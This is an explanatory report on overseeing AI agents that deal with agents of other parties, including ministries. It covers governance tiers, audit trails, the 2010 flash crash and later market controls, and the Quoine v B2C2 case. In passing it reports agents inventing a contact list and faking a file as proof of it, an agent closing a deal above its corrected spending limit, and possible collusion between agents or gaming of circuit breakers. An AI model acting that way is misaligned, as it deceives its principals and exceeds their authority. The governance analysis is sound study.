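# Overseeing AI Agents That Deal with Each Other for Different Parties, Including Governments

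## What changes when agents answer to different parties

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions. A typical agent of 2026 wraps a large language model in software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool (for example, to query a database, send an email or make a payment), observe the result and repeat. Organisations mostly use such agents internally, to write code or process documents, but some agents now also buy, negotiate and exchange data with systems that belong to someone else. An organisation that runs every agent involved can in principle read every record and switch everything off, but when two agents answer to different parties, each party can do this only for its own agent and records.

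Suppose a ministry gives a purchasing agent a budget and a deadline for buying server hardware, and the agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent. The ministry is the purchasing agent's *principal*, meaning the person, firm or public body for whom an agent acts. The supplier is the ministry's *counterparty*, a term that also covers the supplier's agent. The purchasing agent's *authority* is what the ministry has permitted it to do on the ministry's behalf, including how much it may spend and until what date it may act. If the two agents settle quantity, price and delivery, and no person reviews the result before it binds both sides, they have concluded an *automated agreement*.

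### Three tiers of common governance

How much the ministry can do about the supplier's agent depends on their *common governance*, the rules and technical controls that bind both sides. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance between any two agents that interact. Its authors work at Gradient Institute, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid for the work, but the publication does not commit the government to any action.

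| Tier | What binds the agents | Who can apply controls | The ministry's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation alone | The purchasing agent passes an order to the ministry's own payment agent |
| Federated governance | A framework that several organisations share | Each organisation for its own agents, the framework for what crosses between them | The two agents deal under a standing supply contract or on a procurement marketplace |
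| Open environment | At most, standards that some parties adopt voluntarily | Each organisation for its own agents; beyond that, only collective action | The purchasing agent finds an unknown seller's agent on the open internet |

Full control over agents does not guarantee good results. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a digital workspace under one operator. In mid-2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, told to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The operator could still see what was happening, however, and a human eventually ended the search.

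Under federated governance, no single party has authority over all the agents. The shared framework has an agreement layer (obligations, liability, how to settle disputes) and an infrastructure layer (message formats, identity systems, monitoring). The participants may write the framework themselves, or a mediator such as a marketplace may set the terms. A ministry can cap its own agent's spending, but it can hold the supplier to a cooling-off period or a common definition of "delivery" only if the framework contains one. Reid and colleagues count any unit of governing authority as an organisation, down to a division or a team, so federated governance can also apply between two agencies of the same government.

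In an open environment, an organisation can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions, or it can rely on voluntary standards and treat every counterparty as untrusted. No institution has the authority to issue or withdraw identities for all agents, or to halt a failure that spreads between platforms. Technical standards exist for agent identifiers (checkable credentials that link an agent to the party it acts for), but no issuer is widely trusted.

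The boundary between the tiers is less clear than it looks in the table. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there. They also warn that a system built to deal with people changes character once a customer or supplier starts using an agent, and that nobody can enforce disclosure of this. The warning seems to undercut the first claim, because a ministry that believes it is dealing with salespeople may leave the lowest tier when a supplier connects an agent, without choosing to and perhaps without knowing.

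### What organisations had deployed by mid-2026

Most of the systems Reid and colleagues found in industry involved nothing like two agents bargaining. The two main types were internal productivity agents, whose output a person can review or a program can verify, and customer-facing agents with a narrow job and strict guardrails. Organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. The clearest exception was coding tools that start worker agents for parts of a task. Some customer-facing systems chained several components, but often only one was active at a time, and it received the full context from the one before, which left little room for misunderstanding.

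Negotiations between companies were mostly automated on only one side. Pactum's agents negotiated with Walmart's suppliers within preset limits, and HappyRobot's agents negotiated freight rates with carriers. The suppliers still used human negotiators, as the carriers largely did. The arrangement between the ministry and its supplier is therefore a near-term extension of working systems, but it is not yet common. Payments had moved faster. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets holders of certain bank cards authorise an agent to complete purchases.

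This is a snapshot from conversations with a selection of firms in online marketplaces, insurance, finance and agent start-ups. The acknowledgements thank ten people for these conversations, and government is not among the sectors named. It also describes connections that firms make on purpose, but consumers' own agents, which no compliance department has to clear, had already begun using firms' customer services. Nobody seems to know how often a firm's agent meets someone else's without anyone planning it.

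### Four practices at the boundary

Reid and colleagues identify four practices that become harder when agents interact. *Attribution* means establishing which agent, and which principal, caused an outcome. *Authorisation* means keeping each agent within its principal's mandate. *Oversight* means that responsible people can see what the agents do, understand it and intervene. *Evaluation* means establishing whether the agents are fit for their purpose, both before and throughout deployment. All four are difficult even within one organisation.

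**Attribution.** Suppose the servers arrive three weeks late. The ministry's and the supplier's logs both show that the two agents accepted 30 June as the deadline. But in the ministry's system "deadline" means arrival at the data centre, while in the supplier's it means dispatch from the warehouse. Both logs are complete and each agent acted correctly by its own definition, so the fault is the mismatch between the definitions. Finding it requires someone who can compare the two logs and who knows what each side meant by the word.

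By default, nobody can reconstruct what happened across organisations, because each organisation's logs and identity systems don't extend beyond it. The parties lack a common audit trail, a record of actions that an outsider could use to do this. Reid and colleagues propose building one from each participant's logs, with a shared identity system to join them and a cryptographic signature from each participant on its own part. A signature commits the signer to the accuracy of the record but does not prove that the recorded action took place. Some harms also emerge from many actions that were each reasonable, in which case even a perfect joint record would point to everyone who took part rather than to a decisive step.

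**Authorisation.** One worked example in the Gradient study resembles the ministry's case. A buyer authorises its agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware, and the negotiation takes days. Partway through, the buyer realises that it meant 10,000 and corrects the limit in its access-management system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

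*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines an agent's authority at time $t$, written $\mathcal{B}_t^{\text{allowed}}$, as the behaviours that the principal's mandate and the chain of delegation allow. This set does not depend on the agent's own policy. Behaviour outside it is an authority violation, while behaviour outside the agent's own permitted set is a constraint violation. The purchasing agent committed only an authority violation, because its internal check used an old copy of the limit and passed. The paper also requires delegated authority to stay within the delegating agent's own at every step, so an agent with 10,000 dollars to spend cannot authorise a sub-agent to spend 15,000.

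Within one organisation, the mistake would take an afternoon to fix. Between organisations, the supplier may already have allocated stock or committed its own subcontractors, and the ministry cannot reverse the deal alone. It needs the supplier's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed. The ministry can make its agent recheck the limit just before committing. A cooling-off period would also catch errors that this check misses, but the framework has to provide it.

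Officials can watch their own agent, but they cannot inspect the design, instructions or current state of a supplier's agent, or see its dealings with anyone else. If the same sales agent quotes five ministries five different prices, each ministry sees only the price it was quoted.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives an example of a breach that no single agent commits. A financial institution separates an advisory agent from a trading agent with an information barrier. The advisory agent reads data on a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent, whose reply may contain related information, leaving the advisory agent with both. Each agent followed its own rules, and only someone who sees both sequences of steps can detect the problem. The paper proposes a central check that compares each action, before it is taken, with everything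 that came before it. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and two of its authors list the company Kyvvu as an affiliation. This check needs one organisation that can see both agents, which the ministry and its supplier lack.

Kaptein and colleagues think having an official approve every order is useful but incomplete, and they seem right. The official judges the order but not the steps that led to it, and the breach may already have occurred in those steps. Requests for approval also pile up faster than people can read them.

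**Evaluation.** The ministry can test its own agent thoroughly and still learn little about how the two agents behave together, because it cannot run the supplier's agent in its tests. It can write a stand-in or have a second copy of its own agent play the seller, but the results then depend on guesses about how the supplier's agent works.

Testing agents separately can miss conflicts between them. In an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles (pull right) and another on Indian rules (pull left), then put the two on the same simulated road. The trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. Each trained copy would presumably have passed a test in its own country. Because the clash was built in and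 the models are old, the results don't show how often such failures occur in real use, but separate tests can miss this kind of conflict even when it is unplanned and the models are newer.

### How interactions go wrong

The driving failure is miscoordination, one of three failure modes that Hammond and colleagues distinguish by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it, as when the ministry and the supplier both want the servers delivered but interpret the deadline differently. In *conflict*, agents have different but overlapping goals, and they reach an outcome even though another would have made at least one side better off and neither worse off. This includes talks that collapse because both agents hold out, when both sides would have profited from a sale at 9,000 dollars. *Collusion* is cooperation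 where there should be competition, as when the sales agents of two rival suppliers keep their quotes high at the ministry's expense. It is explicit when the parties or their agents communicate to arrange it, and tacit when they only observe and respond to each other's moves. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics (as in the stock-market crash of 2010), problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

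Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise when agents' goals differ from the outcome people want. For the same reason, it is not enough for each agent to serve its own principal faithfully. Even if a purchasing agent and a sales agent are both perfectly obedient, their principals still want different prices.

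### What is special about a public body

A private buyer would face all the difficulties described so far. A ministry must also have legal authority for what it does, give reasons, keep records, and allow appeals.

Agents' legal authority to act for governments is unsettled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says there is a legitimate constitutional question about whether the Australian government may delegate core legislative, executive or judicial functions to autonomous systems without meaningful oversight, since Australia's Constitution presupposes human office-holders. The question is harder when an agent refuses someone a benefit than when it buys servers. But even buying servers is covered by the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, under which the head of a Commonwealth body must govern it in a way that promotes the proper use of public resources, even when software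 spends the money.

Automation has already caused problems with how agencies give reasons and keep records. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on the legal scholars Calo and Citron, who list ways that automated tools undermine administrative law, including outputs without a comprehensible explanation and records too thin for a court to examine. It also cites Coglianese and Lehr, who set out conditions under which machine learning can remain compatible with reason-giving and review, so these problems are not inevitable. They are harder to avoid when an agency negotiates through AI agents, because a losing bidder who asks why the contract went elsewhere needs the record of the whole exchange, and the winning bidder holds half of that record.

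The ministry's own half may not settle the matter either. Reid and colleagues note that a language model's written reasoning need not match what drove its action, and that a readable justification attached to each step carries the same risk. A private buyer can accept that risk if the price is good, but a ministry that owes the losing bidder an explanation may give one that is plausible but had no bearing on the choice. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) raises a related worry, that agents disperse discretion away from the officials who are supposed to exercise it. It also describes expected benefits, such as agents that guide citizens through eligibility rules.

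Who checks a ministry matters as much as what it must do. *Institutional oversight* is review by a body with the power to inspect, stop or correct, such as a regulator, a court or an auditor. *Democratic oversight* is review by elected bodies and the public, and it requires that the dealing be disclosed and open to challenge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) draws a similar distinction within accountability, between democratic control, which keeps government responsive to the public will, and legality, which restrains arbitrary power. The two distinctions don't match exactly, since an auditor may ask whether money was well spent as well as whether it was lawfully spent, but under either one a dealing can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, an auditor can read a confidential negotiation log in full, while a member of parliament who doesn't know that an agent bought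 the servers can't ask about the purchase.

A circuit breaker is a preset rule that slows or stops activity when some measure passes a limit. Reid and colleagues hold that when a circuit breaker protects a shared resource, participants must not know the trigger conditions, because their agents would learn to game them. A regulator can verify a secret threshold, but the public has to take the regulator's word for it.

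Four questions apply to every case of this kind, whether the agents trade shares, match welfare records or act for rival states. Who could see the interaction, and could they see both sides of it? Who could stop it before it took effect? Which person or body was answerable for it, given that nobody can dismiss or punish software? And who could contest the outcome before a court, a regulator or a parliament, or simply as a citizen? The first three questions correspond fairly closely to the practices in the Gradient study. The fourth does not, because dispute clauses and cooling-off periods serve the parties to a deal, and these don't include a losing bidder or a taxpayer who thinks the ministry overpaid.

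## Stock exchanges: the 2010 flash crash and the controls that followed

Stock markets have for decades had people who can compare the logs of both parties to a trade, which the ministry and its supplier lack. Programs that act for rival investors trade with each other all day, and every firm that connects one has accepted the exchange's rules and answers to a regulator. This is an unusually mature form of federated governance. Most of these programs follow fixed instructions rather than planning as an AI agent does, but they too can do damage together even when each obeys its principal.

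### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, took nearly five months to explain the crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (Staff of the CFTC and SEC, 2010) traced the start of the collapse to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The E-mini trades on one electronic exchange, which CME Group runs from Chicago.

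Worries about European government debt had pushed prices down all day, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against further falls. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same manager had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts using methods that took account of price and time.

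High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid holding much for long, so they soon wanted to sell, and with few other buyers around they sold largely to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The two agencies' staff called this "hot potato" trading.

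The passing back and forth mattered because the sell program used volume as a stand-in for the market's capacity to absorb sales. Suppose long-term investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute. The program then sells 900 in the next. If trading firms pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although not one more investor wants to hold them. (These volumes are illustrative; the 9 percent is real.)

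At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard, CME's stop logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It triggers when a chain of orders would otherwise move the price beyond a preset range. During the pause traders can enter and withdraw orders, but no trades take place. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then rose, even though the program kept selling until about 2:51. The pause seems to have interrupted the cascade, but according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting of joint Advisory Committee* (2010), the quantity of waiting orders did not recover afterwards, although the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed again.

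The worst disruption in shares came after futures prices had begun to recover. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were right. Each pause was sensible for the individual firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Sell orders then traded against "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent that some firms posted only to meet a duty to quote something. Other trades took place at prices of up to $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled these trades. They chose the 60 percent line after the event, so an investor who had sold at 55 percent below the earlier price could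 not have known at the time that the sale would stand.

### The dispute over causes

The two agencies' report described the seller only as a large fundamental investor. The press identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The firm replied that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the contract that day and that it had not meant to disrupt anything (CNNMoney, 2010).

CME Group told the SEC that its markets had functioned properly. It also defended the sale as legitimate hedging, and said it made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while it was under way. The daily figure is a weak defence, because the crash took minutes. The 9 percent figure is better, but hot-potato trading inflated the volume, which made the program's share look smaller. A fairer comparison is with other investors who were selling to reduce their holdings. Up to the low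 point, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while all such sellers together sold more than 80,000 net. On those figures, the program was the largest known contributor, but most of the selling pressure came from other sellers.

Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex analyses market data, rejected the official explanation altogether. In Euromoney's *Circular trading*, he argued that someone sold 3,000 contracts at once, which forced every related share and fund to reprice immediately, and that the resulting flood of data overwhelmed the systems that process it. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, maintained that the investigators had enough information to determine the cause.

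The best evidence on the high-frequency traders comes from four economists who used the E-mini's audit trail for 6 May and the three days before it. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour and classed only 16 as high-frequency traders. In the first widely read draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The 2014 version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how the firms took the last contracts on offer at a price just before it moved, leaving slower traders to pay the new one. The final version by Kirilenko and colleagues adds that the firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This should worry a supervisor more than misbehaviour would, because testing these programs on an ordinary day would have shown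 nothing unusual. But the data cover only one futures contract, so they cannot explain the collapse in individual shares.

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. On the day of the crash, he had placed large E-mini sell orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept them. This practice, known as spoofing, makes selling pressure look greater than it is. He later pleaded guilty. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. The official report had not mentioned him, even though the whole E-mini market ran through one exchange with complete records.

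### What each control is for

The SEC had proposed the first of the later controls, Rule 15c3-5, before the crash and adopted it in November 2010. The rule requires the broker that connects a customer to an exchange to check each order before sending it, and to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes in price or size. The broker must control these checks itself, so it can no longer let fast customers send unchecked orders under its name. These checks work like the spending limit on the ministry's agent, except that an outside body requires them and the agent's user cannot switch them off.

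For individual shares, the SEC approved a ban on stub quotes and temporary pauses in 2010. Price bands replaced those pauses from 2013, and they apply on every stock exchange at once. The calculation for a large company's share works like this:

1. Trades over the past five minutes average $40.00. This is the reference price.
2. The permitted distance for such a share, if it costs more than $3, is 5 percent, or $2.00. No exchange may execute a trade below $38.00 or above $42.00.
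3. At 11:00:00 a wave of selling brings the lowest price that any seller asks down to $38.00. The share enters a "limit state". It can still trade at $38.00 but not below.
4. If buyers take all those offers within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues.
5. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a pause of at least five minutes at 11:00:15. It then reopens the share with an auction, which collects orders and finds one price for them.

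The bands move with the average once it has changed by at least 1 percent. If the share had drifted down to an average of $39.00 before the selling began, the lower band would have been $37.05. Because the bands limit only how fast a price falls, a steady slide can lower it a great deal without triggering a pause.

Market-wide halts limit the size of a crash. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13 percent, though neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. At 20 percent, trading ends for the day. The rule in force in 2010 required a fall of at least 10 percent in the Dow Jones index, and the fall in the flash crash was slightly smaller. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8 percent at its worst that afternoon, so the present rule would have stopped trading. The market-wide halt also addresses a lack of coordination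 in 2010, when the futures exchange paused while share trading continued.

The European Union regulates the trading firm more closely. Under its MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, firms must test an algorithm before using it and must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. Their records must also identify the algorithm or person responsible for each investment decision and for its execution, so an investigator can trace an order to a particular program as well as to the firm.

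### The controls in use

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital installed new software on its order router, but a technician missed one of eight servers. The setting that activated the new function on seven servers activated an abandoned function on the eighth, which kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million in 2013, in the first case under Rule 15c3-5. Knight had set a limit for the account in which the unwanted positions built up, but had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. Automated emails had pointed to the fault before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. After trading opened, staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which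 spread the fault to them. Neither a rule requiring a limit nor human oversight without a rehearsed way to stop trading was enough to prevent the loss.

The price controls in force at the time did little to help. Dozens of shares moved by more than 10 percent, but the existing pauses did not apply during the first 15 minutes of trading, and much of the damage occurred at prices that no price band would have blocked.

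On 24 August 2015, trading pauses spread disruption. American markets opened in disorder after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, and the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 securities. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a share. A trading firm prices such a fund by adding up the value of its contents. Many of the contents were paused or not yet open, so firms could not price the funds and stopped bidding, and the funds fell much further than the shares they held. The funds then hit their own bands and paused too. Some reopened at a distorted price, which became the next reference price and set off another pause. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a paused share, and other venues now wait for the listing exchange to reopen it first.

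Market-wide trading halts have had mixed results. In January 2016, China introduced rules that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Prices reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the scheme. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before a halt could trap them. In the United States, a 7 percent fall triggered a halt four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, but prices never reached the next threshold, 13 percent, on those days. An industry working group found that the halts had worked as intended and saw no sign of a similar rush to sell. Its members had helped to run the system they were judging, but the difference from China is plausible because the Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors could take a first halt as a sign that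 the market might soon close for the day.

All of these halts have public thresholds, although the Gradient paper advises that participants should not know what triggers a circuit breaker. China's experience supports that advice, but the March 2020 halts do not. Publishing the thresholds also lets traders check afterwards that the exchange followed its own rule.

A pause seems to help when the problem is a shortage of time, as in 2010, when buyers existed but needed a few seconds to respond. A pause can do harm when it removes information that others need for their own decisions, as in 2015. The committee that advised the two agencies on the flash crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

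### The audit trail and who pays for it

Investigators took so long in 2010 partly because many exchanges and brokers held the records in different formats. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, that would follow every order from its origin to its execution or cancellation and link it to a customer. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016. The database covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not include the sell program if the events of 2010 happened again.

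Investigators use the data. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* mentions a case over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which a trader profits from advance knowledge of someone else's order. But building the CAT had cost $518 million by the end of 2022, almost eight times the original estimate, according to InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire*.

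The exchanges controlled the budget, and a 2023 funding order let them pass their share of the costs on to brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the order, and a federal appeals court annulled it in July 2025. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), the court found that the SEC had not justified the pass-through and had left actual costs out of its economic analysis, but it did not object to the basic formula for dividing fees. The company that runs the database warned that it might not be able to continue without a new funding model. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar formula for an interim period, with no new bills to brokers after 31 March 2028.

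The same two challengers returned to the appeals court, and a think tank supported them in Berry and Coleman (2026), *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*. Citadel also wants $119 million in fees returned. In February, the SEC declined to immediately stop the operators from spending money collected under the annulled plan, according to Law360's *Citadel Securities LLC v. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC* (2026).

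Investors have had less success on privacy. In a suit that began in 2024, they argue that the database seizes their financial data without due process and exposes their private investment choices. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in its *Order Denying Preliminary Injunction* (2024), refused to halt collection, although it accepted that some elements favoured the investors. By July 2026 the case had not moved for a year, and the SEC wanted six more months, according to New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court*, a statement from the investors' lawyers. The SEC had meanwhile ended the reporting of personally identifiable information, which meets part of the complaint but presumably slows investigations in which a customer's identity matters.

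In June 2026 the exchanges told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback" to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) database, and some urged the SEC to take it over (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to do so. It would receive substantially the same data directly and pay for the system with funds that Congress appropriates. It also said that earlier changes had cut projected annual costs by over $100 million. Brokers may not save much, because the SEC recovers its appropriations through fees on the exchanges, which will probably pass them on to brokers (National Law Review, *Letting the CAT in*). But Congress would decide each year whether to fund the surveillance, which would give elected representatives more control than they have over a database owned by 29 exchanges and self-regulatory bodies.

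### AI agents, and what makes this oversight possible

Securities regulators have so far mostly applied existing duties to AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority stated in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 warns brokers that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user intended, or reason through so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. It suggests that firms restrict what agents can access, log their actions and decide which steps need a person's approval. These suggestions cover a firm's own agents and leave interactions between firms to the exchange controls, which work the same way whether a language model or a fixed formula produced the order.

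Those controls depend on features that most dealings between agents lack. The E-mini traded on a single venue, so one operator could see all the trading and stop it within a fraction of a second. Shares trade on many venues, and coordinating their pauses took about three years of rule-making. Each program also reaches the market through a licensed broker, which a regulator can fine or expel. Since 2017 FINRA has required the people who design trading algorithms to register as securities traders, whereas the ministry's supplier may not need a licence.

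Orders are also simple. Each states a security, a quantity, whether to buy or sell, and usually a price, all in a standard format, so two firms cannot disagree about the meaning of "sell 100 at $40" the way the ministry and its supplier disagreed about "deadline". Because thousands of these orders produce a continuous price, a computer can detect trouble by comparing the latest offer with a five-minute average. A ministry that buys servers once a year has no such average. Even on an exchange, this comparison detects only sudden movement, so it would miss tacit collusion that keeps prices steadily too high.

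There is also time to cancel a share trade before money and ownership change hands, because trades do not settle until at least the next business day. But once an agent has released personal data or started a delivery, there may be nothing left to cancel.

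## Contracts made by software: Quoine v B2C2 and who is bound

American exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash because trading firms had accepted rules allowing it. In April 2017 a cryptocurrency platform in Singapore cancelled 13 trades without such a rule, and the firm that had profited from them sued. Five judges heard the appeal in the Singapore Court of Appeal, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), and had to decide how the law of mistake applies when two programs make a contract and no person knows about it.

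### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran the platform and did about 98 percent of the market-making there, which means posting buy and sell orders so that other users have someone to trade with. B2C2, an English company, also made markets on the platform, using software that its director Maxime Boonen had written almost alone. The software was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output.

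1. On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords for several of its systems but forgot to update its own quoting program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped posting orders. Nobody received a warning, because the notification for this fault was switched off.
2. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the remaining orders to exchange ether for bitcoin.
3. On the night of 19 April, the platform valued its users' accounts against the few orders left. It concluded that two traders who had borrowed ether, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
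4. B2C2's software normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. With too few orders to work from, it used a fallback price that Boonen had built in so that the program would not stall. The fallback was 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the going rate was about 0.04.
5. B2C2's offers were now the cheapest left, so the platform matched them with the forced purchases. B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the going rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin.

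The platform did not check whether the two traders could pay. It sold roughly 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5. Quoine's staff found the trades the next day and reversed them.

B2C2 claimed that the reversal broke its contract with Quoine. It won at trial and again on appeal, by four judges to one. The appeal judges rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it, and they left the amount of damages to be decided later.

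### The majority's reasoning

The majority readily found that the trades were contracts. Someone who sets up a program to make or accept offers has agreed in advance to the resulting contracts. The judges drew on a 2007 English case about software that issued insurance policies for insurers, sometimes before the insurer knew that a policy existed.

Quoine's terms weakened its case because they described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that said it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it had posted the statement without telling users that it changed their contract. The majority added that even if the statement had been part of the contract, it would not have applied, since both programs had produced the orders they were designed to produce.

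That left the law of mistake, which in Singapore offers two ways out of a contract. At common law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. In equity, a more flexible body of rules that developed alongside the common law, a court can set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and also acted unconscionably. In an earlier Singapore case, buyers who ordered large numbers of laser printers from a website at a tiny fraction of their usual price could not enforce the sale, because they knew the price was an error.

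In *Quoine* nobody knew anything when the contracts came into being. The majority's solution has three parts.

- **Whose knowledge counts.** A deterministic program can only do what its programmer set it to do, so the court looks at what the programmer knew.
- **When.** The period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is formed. If the programmer or the person running the program discovers a fault in the meantime and leaves it running to profit from the fault, that knowledge counts.
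- **Knowledge of what.** The programmer need not have foreseen the particular accident. The court asks whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of this.

Boonen passed this test. He had cut the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in freak conditions, and that he had not thought in any detail about how a trade at that price might happen. The judge called the design opportunistic but not sinister. The majority also held that the two traders' mistake was to assume that the platform would work, and that they had made no mistake about the terms of the trades.

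In the majority's view, the parties had agreed to trade without knowing the terms in advance and had not bargained for a right to review or cancel the outcome. The majority therefore refused to give them that right afterwards.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former Deputy President of the UK Supreme Court, agreed with most of this, including that there was no mistake about a term. But he would have set the trades aside in equity. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that the trades could only have resulted from a fundamental error. He thought B2C2 had shown that the answer was yes in an email it sent at 6:15 the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

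Mance objected mainly that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet. Under that test, Boonen would have had to foresee the events of that night, or believe that every possible trade at his price would be an error. A programmer with any innocent reason for an extreme fallback price is therefore safe, however absurd the trade. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He rejected the argument that traders can protect themselves with better terms, because the same is true of fraud-like conduct and undue influence, and courts still give relief in those cases.

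The judges disagreed mainly over what a firm accepts when it connects a program to a market. The majority thought it accepts whatever the program does within its programmed limits, while Mance thought it accepts only what a trader could rationally have intended. His test is easy to apply to a price 250 times the market rate but would be hard to apply at one and a half times. On these facts his result seems fairer, because B2C2 stood to gain a very large sum that it recognised as the product of a breakdown. The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, which matters because a firm that resells what it has bought needs to know that it owns it. Quoine could have provided both fairness and certainty by including in its terms a published price limit beyond which the platform would cancel trades.

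### When no programmer foresaw the terms

The majority confined its test to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop differently for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a system closer to that. The AI company Anthropic had its language model Claude run a small office shop, where Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* gave away a PlayStation 5.

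Suppose another firm's purchasing agent had bought the cubes. Nobody wrote a rule that produced the price, so asking why the programmer chose it won't explain it. It's also unclear who the programmer is, since one company trained the model, another may have built the agent around it, and the shop's owner wrote the instructions. Even if someone sets a language model to give nearly the same output each time, its makers won't have foreseen that output, so determinism isn't really the dividing line.

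The test still works in one situation, where the buyer instructed its agent to look for sales agents that can be talked into giving things away. That instruction is good evidence that the buyer knew about this type of mistake and meant to exploit it. Without such evidence, the seller would nearly always have to honour the sale. The test also gives buyers a reason not to oversee their agents, because whatever a buyer learns before the deal closes can count against it.

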